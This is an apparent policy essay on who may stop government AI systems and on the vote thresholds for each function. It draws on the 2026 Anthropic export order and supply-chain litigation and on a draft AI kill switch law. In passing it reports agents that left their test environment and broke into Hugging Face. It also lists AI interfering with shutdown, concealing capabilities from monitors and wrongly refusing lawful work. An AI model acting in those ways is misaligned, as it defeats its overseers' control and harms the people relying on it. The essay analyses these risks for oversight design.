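Collusion is more dangerous. The table shows the most that colluding officials can do and the chance that enough officials are hostile to do it. It assumes that each official has a 5% chance of being hostile in the case of an outside enemy, and a 20% chance in the case of plotters inside the government.

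| Colluding officials | What they can do | Outside enemy | Inside plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Pause for 1 day in 30 | 30.2% | 79% |
| Two | Pause for 2 days in 30, back to back | 4.4% | 42% |
| Three | Keep the system off permanently | 0.38% | 15% |
| Five | Start, restart or end the action at will | 0.0006% | 0.47% |

Three officials can keep the system off because each can pause it once every 30 days and together they can extend each pause to 14 days, which allows 42 days of pauses every 30 days. They can also block an early restart, which needs five votes. Allowing only one extension in any 30 days would limit them to one 14-day pause and two one-day pauses, a total of 16 days, or 53% of the time. But if three honest officials knew that a fault remained after 14 days, they would have to convince two colleagues to end the action, using any remaining one-day pauses while they tried.

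The design also fails when a one-day stop is long enough to do the harm, as when the terrorist group needs only an afternoon or the election count takes six hours. In either case, a single accomplice can trigger the stop, and a restart vote that takes six hours comes too late.

A shorter pause would help only if the officials could investigate and vote within it. Everyone knows the date of an election count in advance, so the rules could require two votes for a pause that night, though inside plotters would still have a 42% chance of having enough accomplices. It may be better for people to take over the work during a pause. Election staff could compare the totals by hand, and bank investigators could approve urgent freezes. This would cost money and require enough trained staff on duty.

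The most serious failure occurs if plotters control five officials. Under an unlimited 1-of-7 rule, either of the two honest officials could stop them, but here the plotters can vote to restart the system after every pause. The rules could bar a restart during the first 24 hours of a pause, although a lone saboteur could then always halt the system for a full day. Even then, the two honest officials can halt the system for only 48 hours in every 30 days, which helps only if a court or the legislature can act within that time.

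## Who may legally stop an AI system

If the freezing system runs on a company's AI model, at least two parties besides the seven officials may be able to stop it. A government department could order the company to withdraw the model, and the company could restrict or withdraw it without an order. Either would halt the system without a vote from any of the seven, although the rules for the officials assume that nobody else can stop it.

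The damage that a legal power to stop an AI system could do depends on who holds it, what they must show before using it, how soon a court can review the decision, and whether the system stays off until then.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which cited national security, included foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

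A stop can be no narrower than the smallest part of a system that its operator can switch off separately. The freezing system could stop work on one bank's accounts because it records which bank holds each account. Anthropic had no record of nationality, so an order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown.

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. They treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without prior public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had used export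 controls to cut off access to an AI model.

Whether export law reaches that far depends on what the department was controlling. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, are the clearest case. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. It is much less clear that using a model remotely is an export at all. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law plainly covered it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* makes the related point that export law deals with separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can use a hosted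 model at any time.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department can act through an "is informed" letter without first getting an independent review of such a disagreement.

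CEPA, a Washington research organisation, says the government suddenly lifted the ban after several weeks of uncertainty. So the same government imposed the ban and decided when to end it.

Rozenshtein accepts that the order had a plausible legal basis, although he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a separate case. He objects to the process, because the letter set out no standard, relied on disputed technical claims, and arrived during a long quarrel between the administration and the company. He argues that if the government wants to switch advanced models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

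Other critics focused on the harm the stop caused. CEPA argues that the stop hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the government may have had a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was deliberately using a kill switch against Europe. But a European agency whose system ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model that night whatever the government's motive.

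### Who could order a stop under the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the US government an explicit power to stop AI models. The draft is dated 13 July 2026, a week before OpenAI's staff found evidence linking their agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The first part would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. It would apply to AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million, from companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A law could require only these capabilities and leave companies to decide when to use them.

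The second part would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to act, working through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need the agreement of either, so one cabinet member could make the decision alone.

The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

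- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. A model that ignored an instruction at a power station could meet the definition of a loss of control without hurting anyone. Omitting a minimum makes sense there, because a government that had to wait for ten deaths could not use the power to prevent them. But AI systems often misunderstand what people want, and a Secretary looking for a reason to act could describe many ordinary errors as the pursuit of an unintended goal.

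The power is narrow in other ways. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, so a credible warning is not enough. The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI test, so OpenAI could argue that the Secretary had no power to intervene. The government could reply that the draft describes red-teaming, the main kind of testing it excludes, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs.

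The draft also has a gap for new models. It covers a company only if the company offers the technology to outsiders, so the Secretary may have no power over a model that the company uses only internally. If a court counted each model separately, a model released this year would also fall outside the draft, because it had no revenue last year. The Secretary could probably close these gaps, since the draft requires annual updates to the definitions.

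The draft would probably not have authorised the June order because, on the reported facts, a tester had found a weakness before it caused any serious harm. However, the draft doesn't limit the government's export powers, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter and avoid the draft's safeguards.

### What holds while the company appeals

Under the draft, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company could wait a week and be refused without receiving any reasons. It could also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order within 60 days. The order has no expiry date, and the draft does not specify what the company must show before it can restart the model.

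The same court's handling of Anthropic's dispute with the US military suggests how long this might take. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March 2026. On 8 April the court agreed to hear the case quickly but refused to suspend the government's decision in the meantime. It ruled on 25 September, 200 days after the petition. At that speed, a wrongful order under the AI Kill Switch Act could last more than six months without anyone having to renew it, whereas a federal judge's temporary restraining order normally lasts at most 14 days.

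An order to stop an AI system has to stay in force for some time after a company objects, because a developer should not be able to keep an out-of-control model running by filing a petition. This reason applies in the first hours and perhaps the first weeks, when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong, but it is much weaker after two months. If the order expired by then unless a court confirmed it, the government would have to show its evidence.

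Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which would probably matter more to the largest companies than the fine.

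The draft also describes measures short of a shutdown. The Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to:

- slow the model down, or limit its users or computing power
- disable one of its capabilities
- suspend it
- move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

Going back to an earlier version of the system would do most to protect services such as ambulance dispatch. But the Secretary would only have to consider this option, and it wouldn't help if the earlier version had the same fault. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The draft doesn't repeat this duty for individual orders, though they must be proportionate to the incident.

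A company that receives an order must keep the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The government then verifies compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary. OpenAI's incomplete shutdown after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that this check could be important. The Secretary must also report each order to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline.

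### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

In the European Union, the European Commission holds the power to withdraw a general-purpose AI model and acts through its AI Office. Under Article 93 of the 2024 AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

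Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The article doesn't repeat this condition for withdrawing a model, which only has to be necessary and appropriate, so the more drastic measure has the looser test, at least on paper. The Commission may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer and accept binding promises instead of ordering a measure, but it doesn't have to.

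A developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a court suspends it. The procedure suits a regulator that has weeks to investigate, but it would be too slow to stop agents that were already breaking into another company's systems. The Act also does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help anyone stop an autonomous weapon.

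### Contracts, trained refusals and off switches

A company that supplies an AI model has several ways to limit what its customers do, and people often call all of these a "veto".

| Limit | How it works | Can the company halt work in progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | No, though it can object, sue or end the contract |
| Trained refusal | Training makes the model decline certain requests | Not on demand, because any refusal comes from the model |
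| Control of access | The company runs the model and can cut customers off | Yes |

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June because it controlled access to them. It had no such control over the versions of Claude that the US military was using. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic supplies a model to the military or one of its main contractors, which then runs it on other companies' cloud systems. After that, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask. The model does not change until the military replaces it with a newly trained one, which the military and its cloud providers test first.

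The court relied on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. It called the restrictions on military use "a purely contractual limit". If an officer broke them, Anthropic might never find out, and whether Claude did the work would depend on how Anthropic had trained it. The ordinary commercial version also has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use. The military version only records a risk score for each request, which it can't act on and Anthropic can't see.

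One of Anthropic's proposals did resemble a vote. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the military, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Under such a rule, certain operations would need Anthropic's approval to start. Anthropic would still have no way to stop one, and the military could physically go ahead without calling. But an officer who followed the rule and couldn't reach anyone at Anthropic would have to wait, which could be serious during an attack.

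### How the dispute reached two courts

The US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Hegseth objected to a private company having any veto over the military.

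At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

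The government had accused the vendor of wanting a stop power, and it used one of its own against that vendor. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

The California district court ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law, section 3252, was unlawful. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The judge read this as covering secret acts, not a company's open refusal to accept a contract term. She also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with the company.

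Anthropic had also complained that it received no hearing before the designation. The court accepted that the government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Its example, very close to the one used here, was freezing the assets of a suspected terrorist group that might otherwise move its money. The court found no comparable urgency in Anthropic's case.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Act's broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, even without a bad motive.

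The exclusion therefore remained in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

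### Whether a supplier can disable a model in use

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it had no kill switch for a deployed model. The district court noted that the government had backed away from Michael's claim, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government also abandoned it in the D.C. Circuit.

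The D.C. Circuit relied on training instead. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Under this argument, a restriction built in months earlier could take effect during a battle without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

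*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives longer extracts. The majority replied to the point about the kill switch that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". A model that nobody can alter is safe from interference, but it soon goes out of date, and Anthropic trains its replacement. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law. The two courts therefore disagreed more about whether the law also covered what Anthropic might put into its next model than about what it could do to a running one.

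The district court also answered this worry by pointing out that the department decides when to install a new model and can test it first. Testing is likely to catch frequent refusals but can easily miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 100, testers who try 1,000 realistic requests will almost certainly see a refusal. If it wrongly refuses one in 10,000, they have only a 10% chance of seeing one, and they would need about 30,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%. A commander therefore has some reason to worry about refusals that testing did not reveal.

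But that worry applies to every supplier. According to the district court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's main example of a refusal came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The government also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael identified no step the company had taken to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to the use. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage an operation, but the D.C. Circuit didn't think the 2018 law required sabotage.

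Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

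CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Almost every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, any of those refusals could count as a manipulation, and the Secretary has broad discretion over whether it leads to an exclusion.

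### When the government can change vendors

Anyone who wants to misuse an AI system for mass surveillance needs a model that will comply and a company willing to supply it. A company that refuses is in a similar position to the soldiers and clerks who might once have refused an unlawful order. But Anthropic's restrictions also applied to lawful uses, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority thought the president and the Secretary should decide how to balance the risks. That argument is strong for lawful operations, but much less reassuring if the people making the decision are the ones planning the abuse.

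Competition also limits what one vendor's refusal can achieve. Suppose four companies offer equally good models, and each has a 50% chance of refusing to help with an abuse, independently of the others. If the government could use only one of them, a refusal would block the abuse half the time. If it could try all four, the abuse would be blocked only if all four refused, a chance of about 6%. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

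The same competition makes a vendor's wrongful refusal less harmful. If one company's model won't do a lawful and urgent job, the department can use another, provided it has already installed and tested one. Having that backup gives the department less to fear from any vendor and less reason to punish one that refuses. Without it, even a good-faith contract dispute can leave the department without a model it needs.

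A vendor can withhold the next version of a model, but this does not stop an operation in progress, because the customer's current model keeps running. The customer instead falls behind over a year or two. Withholding the next version resembles letting an authorisation lapse by not renewing it, except that the customer can keep using the old model.

### Should one official hold the switch?

The table sets the government's powers side by side. The Secretary of War's power is the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

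| Power | Who decides | Finding required | During a challenge | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Commerce Department | Not published | Not published | None announced; lifted after several weeks |
| AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Order stays in force | None |
| 2018 supply chain law | Secretary of War | A significant risk, with no milder remedy reasonably available | Court let it stay in force | None |
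| EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | Stays in force unless a court suspends it | None specified |

Supporters of giving the government power to stop AI systems have a good argument that it could act quickly. One official can act before a committee meets, and a company may hesitate because it would lose money. Days before the June letter, Amodei himself argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. But he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Rozenshtein points out that the June order came without any published standard.

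Critics doubt that one official would use the power only for safety. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight asks who gets to use a kill switch and on what evidence, and notes that the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models ten days before the order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* observes that all software has vulnerabilities, and asks whether the government may now shut down an AI company's model whenever somebody finds one. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in Lawfare's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's draft names the person who would use it, but its definition of a loss of control leaves the question of when a shutdown is justified largely to that person's judgment.

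A duty to consult may not restrain that official much. Section 3252 required Hegseth to consult other officials, determine in writing that no milder measure was reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He announced the designation four days before the formal decision, and seems to have consulted others only after he had decided. The district court found only boilerplate statements about milder measures, and found that none of the six notices to congressional committees identified the ones he had considered.

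Requiring consent would be stronger. Suppose an enemy has a 5% chance of controlling each of three officials, and each official has a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency, as in the earlier examples.

| Who must agree | Enemy can order a stop | Officials order a justified stop |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Secretary alone | 5% | 60% |
| The Secretary and at least one of the other two | 0.5% | 50% |
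| The Secretary and both of the others | 0.01% | 22% |

Requiring one of the other two officials to agree makes a hostile stop order about ten times less likely and blocks only a sixth of justified ones. It would probably block fewer if the officials shared their evidence. Requiring both to agree would block most justified stop orders.

These figures assume that the three officials act independently, but the president can dismiss all three. If the president wants a company's model shut off for political reasons, requiring a second signature may add little protection. Someone outside the president's control, such as a judge, would need the power to refuse, at least when the government wants to keep the model off beyond the first few days.

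## Which asymmetry suits which government function

A rule that takes five officials to start a system and one to stop it would be dangerous for some government functions. If an AI system guided air traffic under that rule, one nervous official could halt it while thousands of aircraft were in the sky. If an AI system checked officials for corruption, one corrupt official could switch it off. A government therefore has to choose the rule separately for each function.

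### Five questions

The answers to five questions settle most of the choice:

1. How bad is a wrongful start, and can anyone undo it?
2. How bad is a wrongful stop, and can anyone undo it?
3. Does the system have a safe idle state?
4. How much time do people have to decide?
5. Who gains if the system halts?

The harm from a wrongful start determines the start threshold, while the stop threshold depends on how the harm from a missed stop compares with the harm from a wrongful stop. The table extends the earlier calculation of the best stop threshold, using the same assumptions about how often faults occur and how well the seven officials spot them.

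| Missed stop, compared with a wrongful stop | Best stop threshold |
|---|---|
| More than 3,800 times as bad | 1-of-7 |
| 26 to 3,800 times as bad | 2-of-7 |
| Between one sixth as bad and 26 times as bad | 3-of-7 |
| Between 1/860 and one sixth as bad | 4-of-7 |
| Less than 1/860 as bad | 5-of-7 or more |

These ranges are wide, so a rough idea of the stakes is usually enough.

A system can stop when it loses contact with its overseers if it has a safe idle state. Otherwise it needs a fallback. If there isn't time for officials to vote on each action, they have to approve limits in advance. The table assumes honest mistakes, so it may not apply when somebody would gain a lot from a halt. In that case, stopping should take more votes, or the power to stop should belong to people who don't gain. Anyone who gains from the halt will also want it to last, so they shouldn't control the restart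 either.

### The rules for seven functions

The next table applies the questions to seven functions. Entries in italics follow existing US rules, most of which were not designed with AI in mind. The other entries are proposals based on the five questions, for a board like the one in the example.

| Function | Start | Stop | Default | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive strikes | 5-of-7 for each list of targets | *Anyone who sees a danger (artillery crews)* | *End the attack outside its limits of time and area* | Same as the start |
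| Arrest and detention | *One judge, for a warrant* | *One judge can order release* | Release, *unless a judge finds grounds, normally within 48 hours* | New evidence and a judge |
| Mass surveillance | 5-of-7 and a judge | 1-of-7 | Lapse after 30 days, *as wiretap orders do* | Same as the start |
| Ending benefits | 5-of-7 for the method, then a caseworker for each person | 1-of-7 for the method, or the caseworker for one person | *Welfare payments continue until a hearing* | After a review of past decisions |
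| Missile defence | 5-of-7 in advance, for a set area and period | *An operator* | Continue within the limits | An operator, after a check |
| Power grid and air traffic control | 5-of-7 for planned disruption, *one operator in an emergency* | One operator for a single instruction, 3-of-7 for the whole system | Keep essential services running, then hand over to people | In stages, after tests |
| Auditing officials and keeping logs | 1-of-7 | 5-of-7 and an outside body | Keep recording and raise an alarm | Automatic |

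Strikes, arrests and surveillance suit the original asymmetry best. A strike on the wrong house kills people, while a cancelled strike can often go ahead later. US Army artillery crews already use a 1-of-n stop, in which anyone who sees something unsafe can call "check firing" and the guns stop. An AI system would also need to check who is calling, but requiring a second person to agree would delay the stop when a strike is about to hit the wrong target.

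US law already requires a judge to approve an arrest, either beforehand with a warrant or soon afterward. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a judge must normally review a warrantless arrest within 48 hours. AI could strain this safeguard through volume alone. A judge can read ten requests a day, but 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day would leave about 29 seconds for each. The start rule therefore needs a limit on the number of arrests as well as a vote.

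A federal wiretap order requires approval from both a senior Justice Department official and a judge. It lasts at most 30 days, and extending it requires a new application. These orders target particular suspects, so an AI system that watches everyone should have to meet at least as high a standard. Officials can still search stored recordings after the system is halted, so a stop order has to cover searches as well as new collection.

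### When there is no time to vote

Missile defence leaves too little time for a vote on each shot. In May 2026, defence under secretary Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee that a planned space-based interceptor might hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). If each of seven officials had an even chance of answering within 90 seconds, the chance of at least five answering in time would be only 23%.

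Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. The exemption for defences seems necessary, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, about the effective range of the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships. The group also argues that operators with very little time approve whatever the machine recommends, so five seconds is a minimum for noticing an obvious mistake and far too short for weighing evidence.

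But a wrongful start can be deadly in missile defence too. In 2003, US Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. Officials can reduce this danger by voting in advance on narrow limits, such as the area the system covers and the minimum speed of an object it may fire at. They can take days over that decision, and an operator can still switch the system off if it starts tracking friendly aircraft.

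### When stopping does the harm

Air traffic control cannot safely shut down while aircraft are flying, but it can safely stop accepting new flights. On 11 January 2023, after a system that distributes safety notices to pilots failed, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for about an hour and a half. Aircraft already in the air continued to their destinations. If an AI system helped to control traffic, one official could be allowed to halt departures, but shutting down the whole system could require more votes and human controllers ready to take over.

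The start rule also needs an exception for emergencies, such as a spreading failure in the electricity grid. On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. The official investigation concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time might have prevented the failure from spreading. Cutting power to a district is serious enough to require several votes when there is time. But if a failure is spreading, waiting for five officials to vote could let the blackout reach the people the vote is meant to protect, so one operator should be able to cut the power and explain afterwards.

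An operator could abuse the exception by declaring an emergency to black out an opposition stronghold. The other officials need the power to reverse the cut quickly, and engineers outside the operator's control room need access to the readings used to justify it.

### Cutting off a benefit is a new action

Ending someone's benefits should have to meet the start threshold, even though it stops payments, because losing the rent money is a new harm to the claimant. If an agency classified it as a stop, one official or one computer program could do it alone. More generally, an agency should treat a decision as a start if it takes away something the person was receiving. The agency could still end payments to a fraudster, but it would have to show fraud first.

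In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. If a claim didn't match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer checked after their benefits had ended. If no answer came within ten days, MiDAS could find the claimant guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it all.

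The agency later reviewed the findings of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015.

| Who made the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | About 40,200 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | About 22,600 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 fraud findings made by MiDAS alone put the error rate at 93%. These error rates are shares of the fraud findings, not of all claims, and together they represent about 44,000 wrongful findings. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

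MiDAS findings that involved a person were wrong about half as often as those that didn't. Some of that difference may come from which cases people handled, since the agency didn't assign them at random. Even so, a 44% error rate is indefensible for accusations of fraud, so requiring a person to take part isn't enough. MiDAS also had the wrong default, because it treated silence as grounds for punishment when the claimant had most likely never seen the question.

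The system produced about 93 fraud findings a day, too many for seven officials to vote on each one. The officials could instead have voted on the method after testing it on a few hundred old cases. A caseworker would then have had to examine each claimant's records before accusing anyone. If a caseworker can examine ten cases a day, the agency would have needed about ten caseworkers every day.

US courts already vary the procedure required for ending government benefits according to how much harm a mistake would do. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ends welfare payments, since a family without them may have nothing to live on while it appeals. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to end disability benefits first and hold a full hearing later, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need.

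An agency that uses one AI system to pay benefits and another to end them needs different rules for stopping each. One official should be able to halt the system that ends benefits, because people keep their income when it stops. Halting the payment system could leave thousands of people without food, so that system needs a fallback, such as repeating last month's payments.

### AI that watches officials

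When an AI system audits officials or logs what they do, switching it off is the dangerous act. A missing night of records may be impossible to reconstruct, and the officials under scrutiny are likely to gain the most from a halt. Switching on a system that only records does much less harm. The thresholds should therefore be reversed, so that one vote can start the system but many are needed to stop it.

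Stopping a log wrongly could hide a theft of public money. If that is 100 times as bad as leaving a faulty log running, the best stop threshold under the earlier assumptions is 4-of-7, even when every official is honest. If each official has a 20% chance of being part of a plot, as in the earlier plot case, the chance that plotters can stop the log is 79% under a 1-of-7 rule, 3.3% under 4-of-7 and 0.47% under 5-of-7. These figures are of little use if the person under investigation appointed all seven officials, so stopping the log should also require the consent of an outside body, such as a court or the legislature's auditor.

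The dismissal of US inspectors general in 2025 tested how well the law protects human auditors. Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies. A president can remove one without anyone else's consent, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them immediately, without that notice. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

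The notice period delays the stop and gives Congress time to object, but no vote. Because there was no second vote to obtain and no prompt remedy, a president who ignored the delay lost little. Supporters of broad presidential power argue that an elected president must be able to remove any senior official in the executive branch, and an inspector who does the job badly shouldn't be permanent. But a rule requiring someone outside the executive branch to confirm the reasons before a removal took effect would still serve both purposes.

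The inspectors' offices stayed open under acting heads after the dismissals. Someone could likewise silence an auditing system without switching it off, by replacing its model, cutting its access to data or instructing it to ignore certain accounts. The high stop threshold should therefore cover any change that reduces what the system examines or records.

Individual users currently control some of this. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* notes that some AI products let users turn their audit trail, a log of their requests and the results, on or off. Graham (2026) covered the guidance that August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. If an agency captures the log and uses it for official business, such as an investigation, it becomes a federal record, and the agency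 may destroy it only under an approved schedule. A log that an employee keeps purely for convenience is probably a personal file. These rules protect logs that already exist as records. Federal law also requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, but in practice, a user who can turn off the audit trail can prevent the log from existing. Agencies should remove that option for high-consequence actions.

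An auditing system that is hard to stop can do serious harm if it goes wrong. Under a 5-of-7 stop rule, the officials would leave it running in most cases with a real fault. That may be tolerable if the system only keeps records, but not if it can suspend staff or block payments. One official should be able to pause those powers while the recording continues. The records also need protection, because a blackmailer could exploit a complete log of officials' messages. Reading the records could require several votes, even though one vote is enough to make them.

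Agencies can also allow an action only while it is being logged, so plotters who disable the log also halt their own operation. This works for account freezes and arrests, but it would be reckless for ambulance dispatch, where a saboteur could stop the ambulances by disabling the log.

### What US rules require for nuclear weapons

US nuclear policy explicitly covers stopping as well as starting. In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed that a person would remain "in the loop" for decisions to initiate or terminate the use of nuclear weapons, and for carrying them out, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year had already written human control of nuclear decisions into law. The advocacy group Encode explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that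 the act allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps final authorisation with people.

A newer proposal is stricter about starting. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", wording that doesn't cover a decision to end nuclear use.

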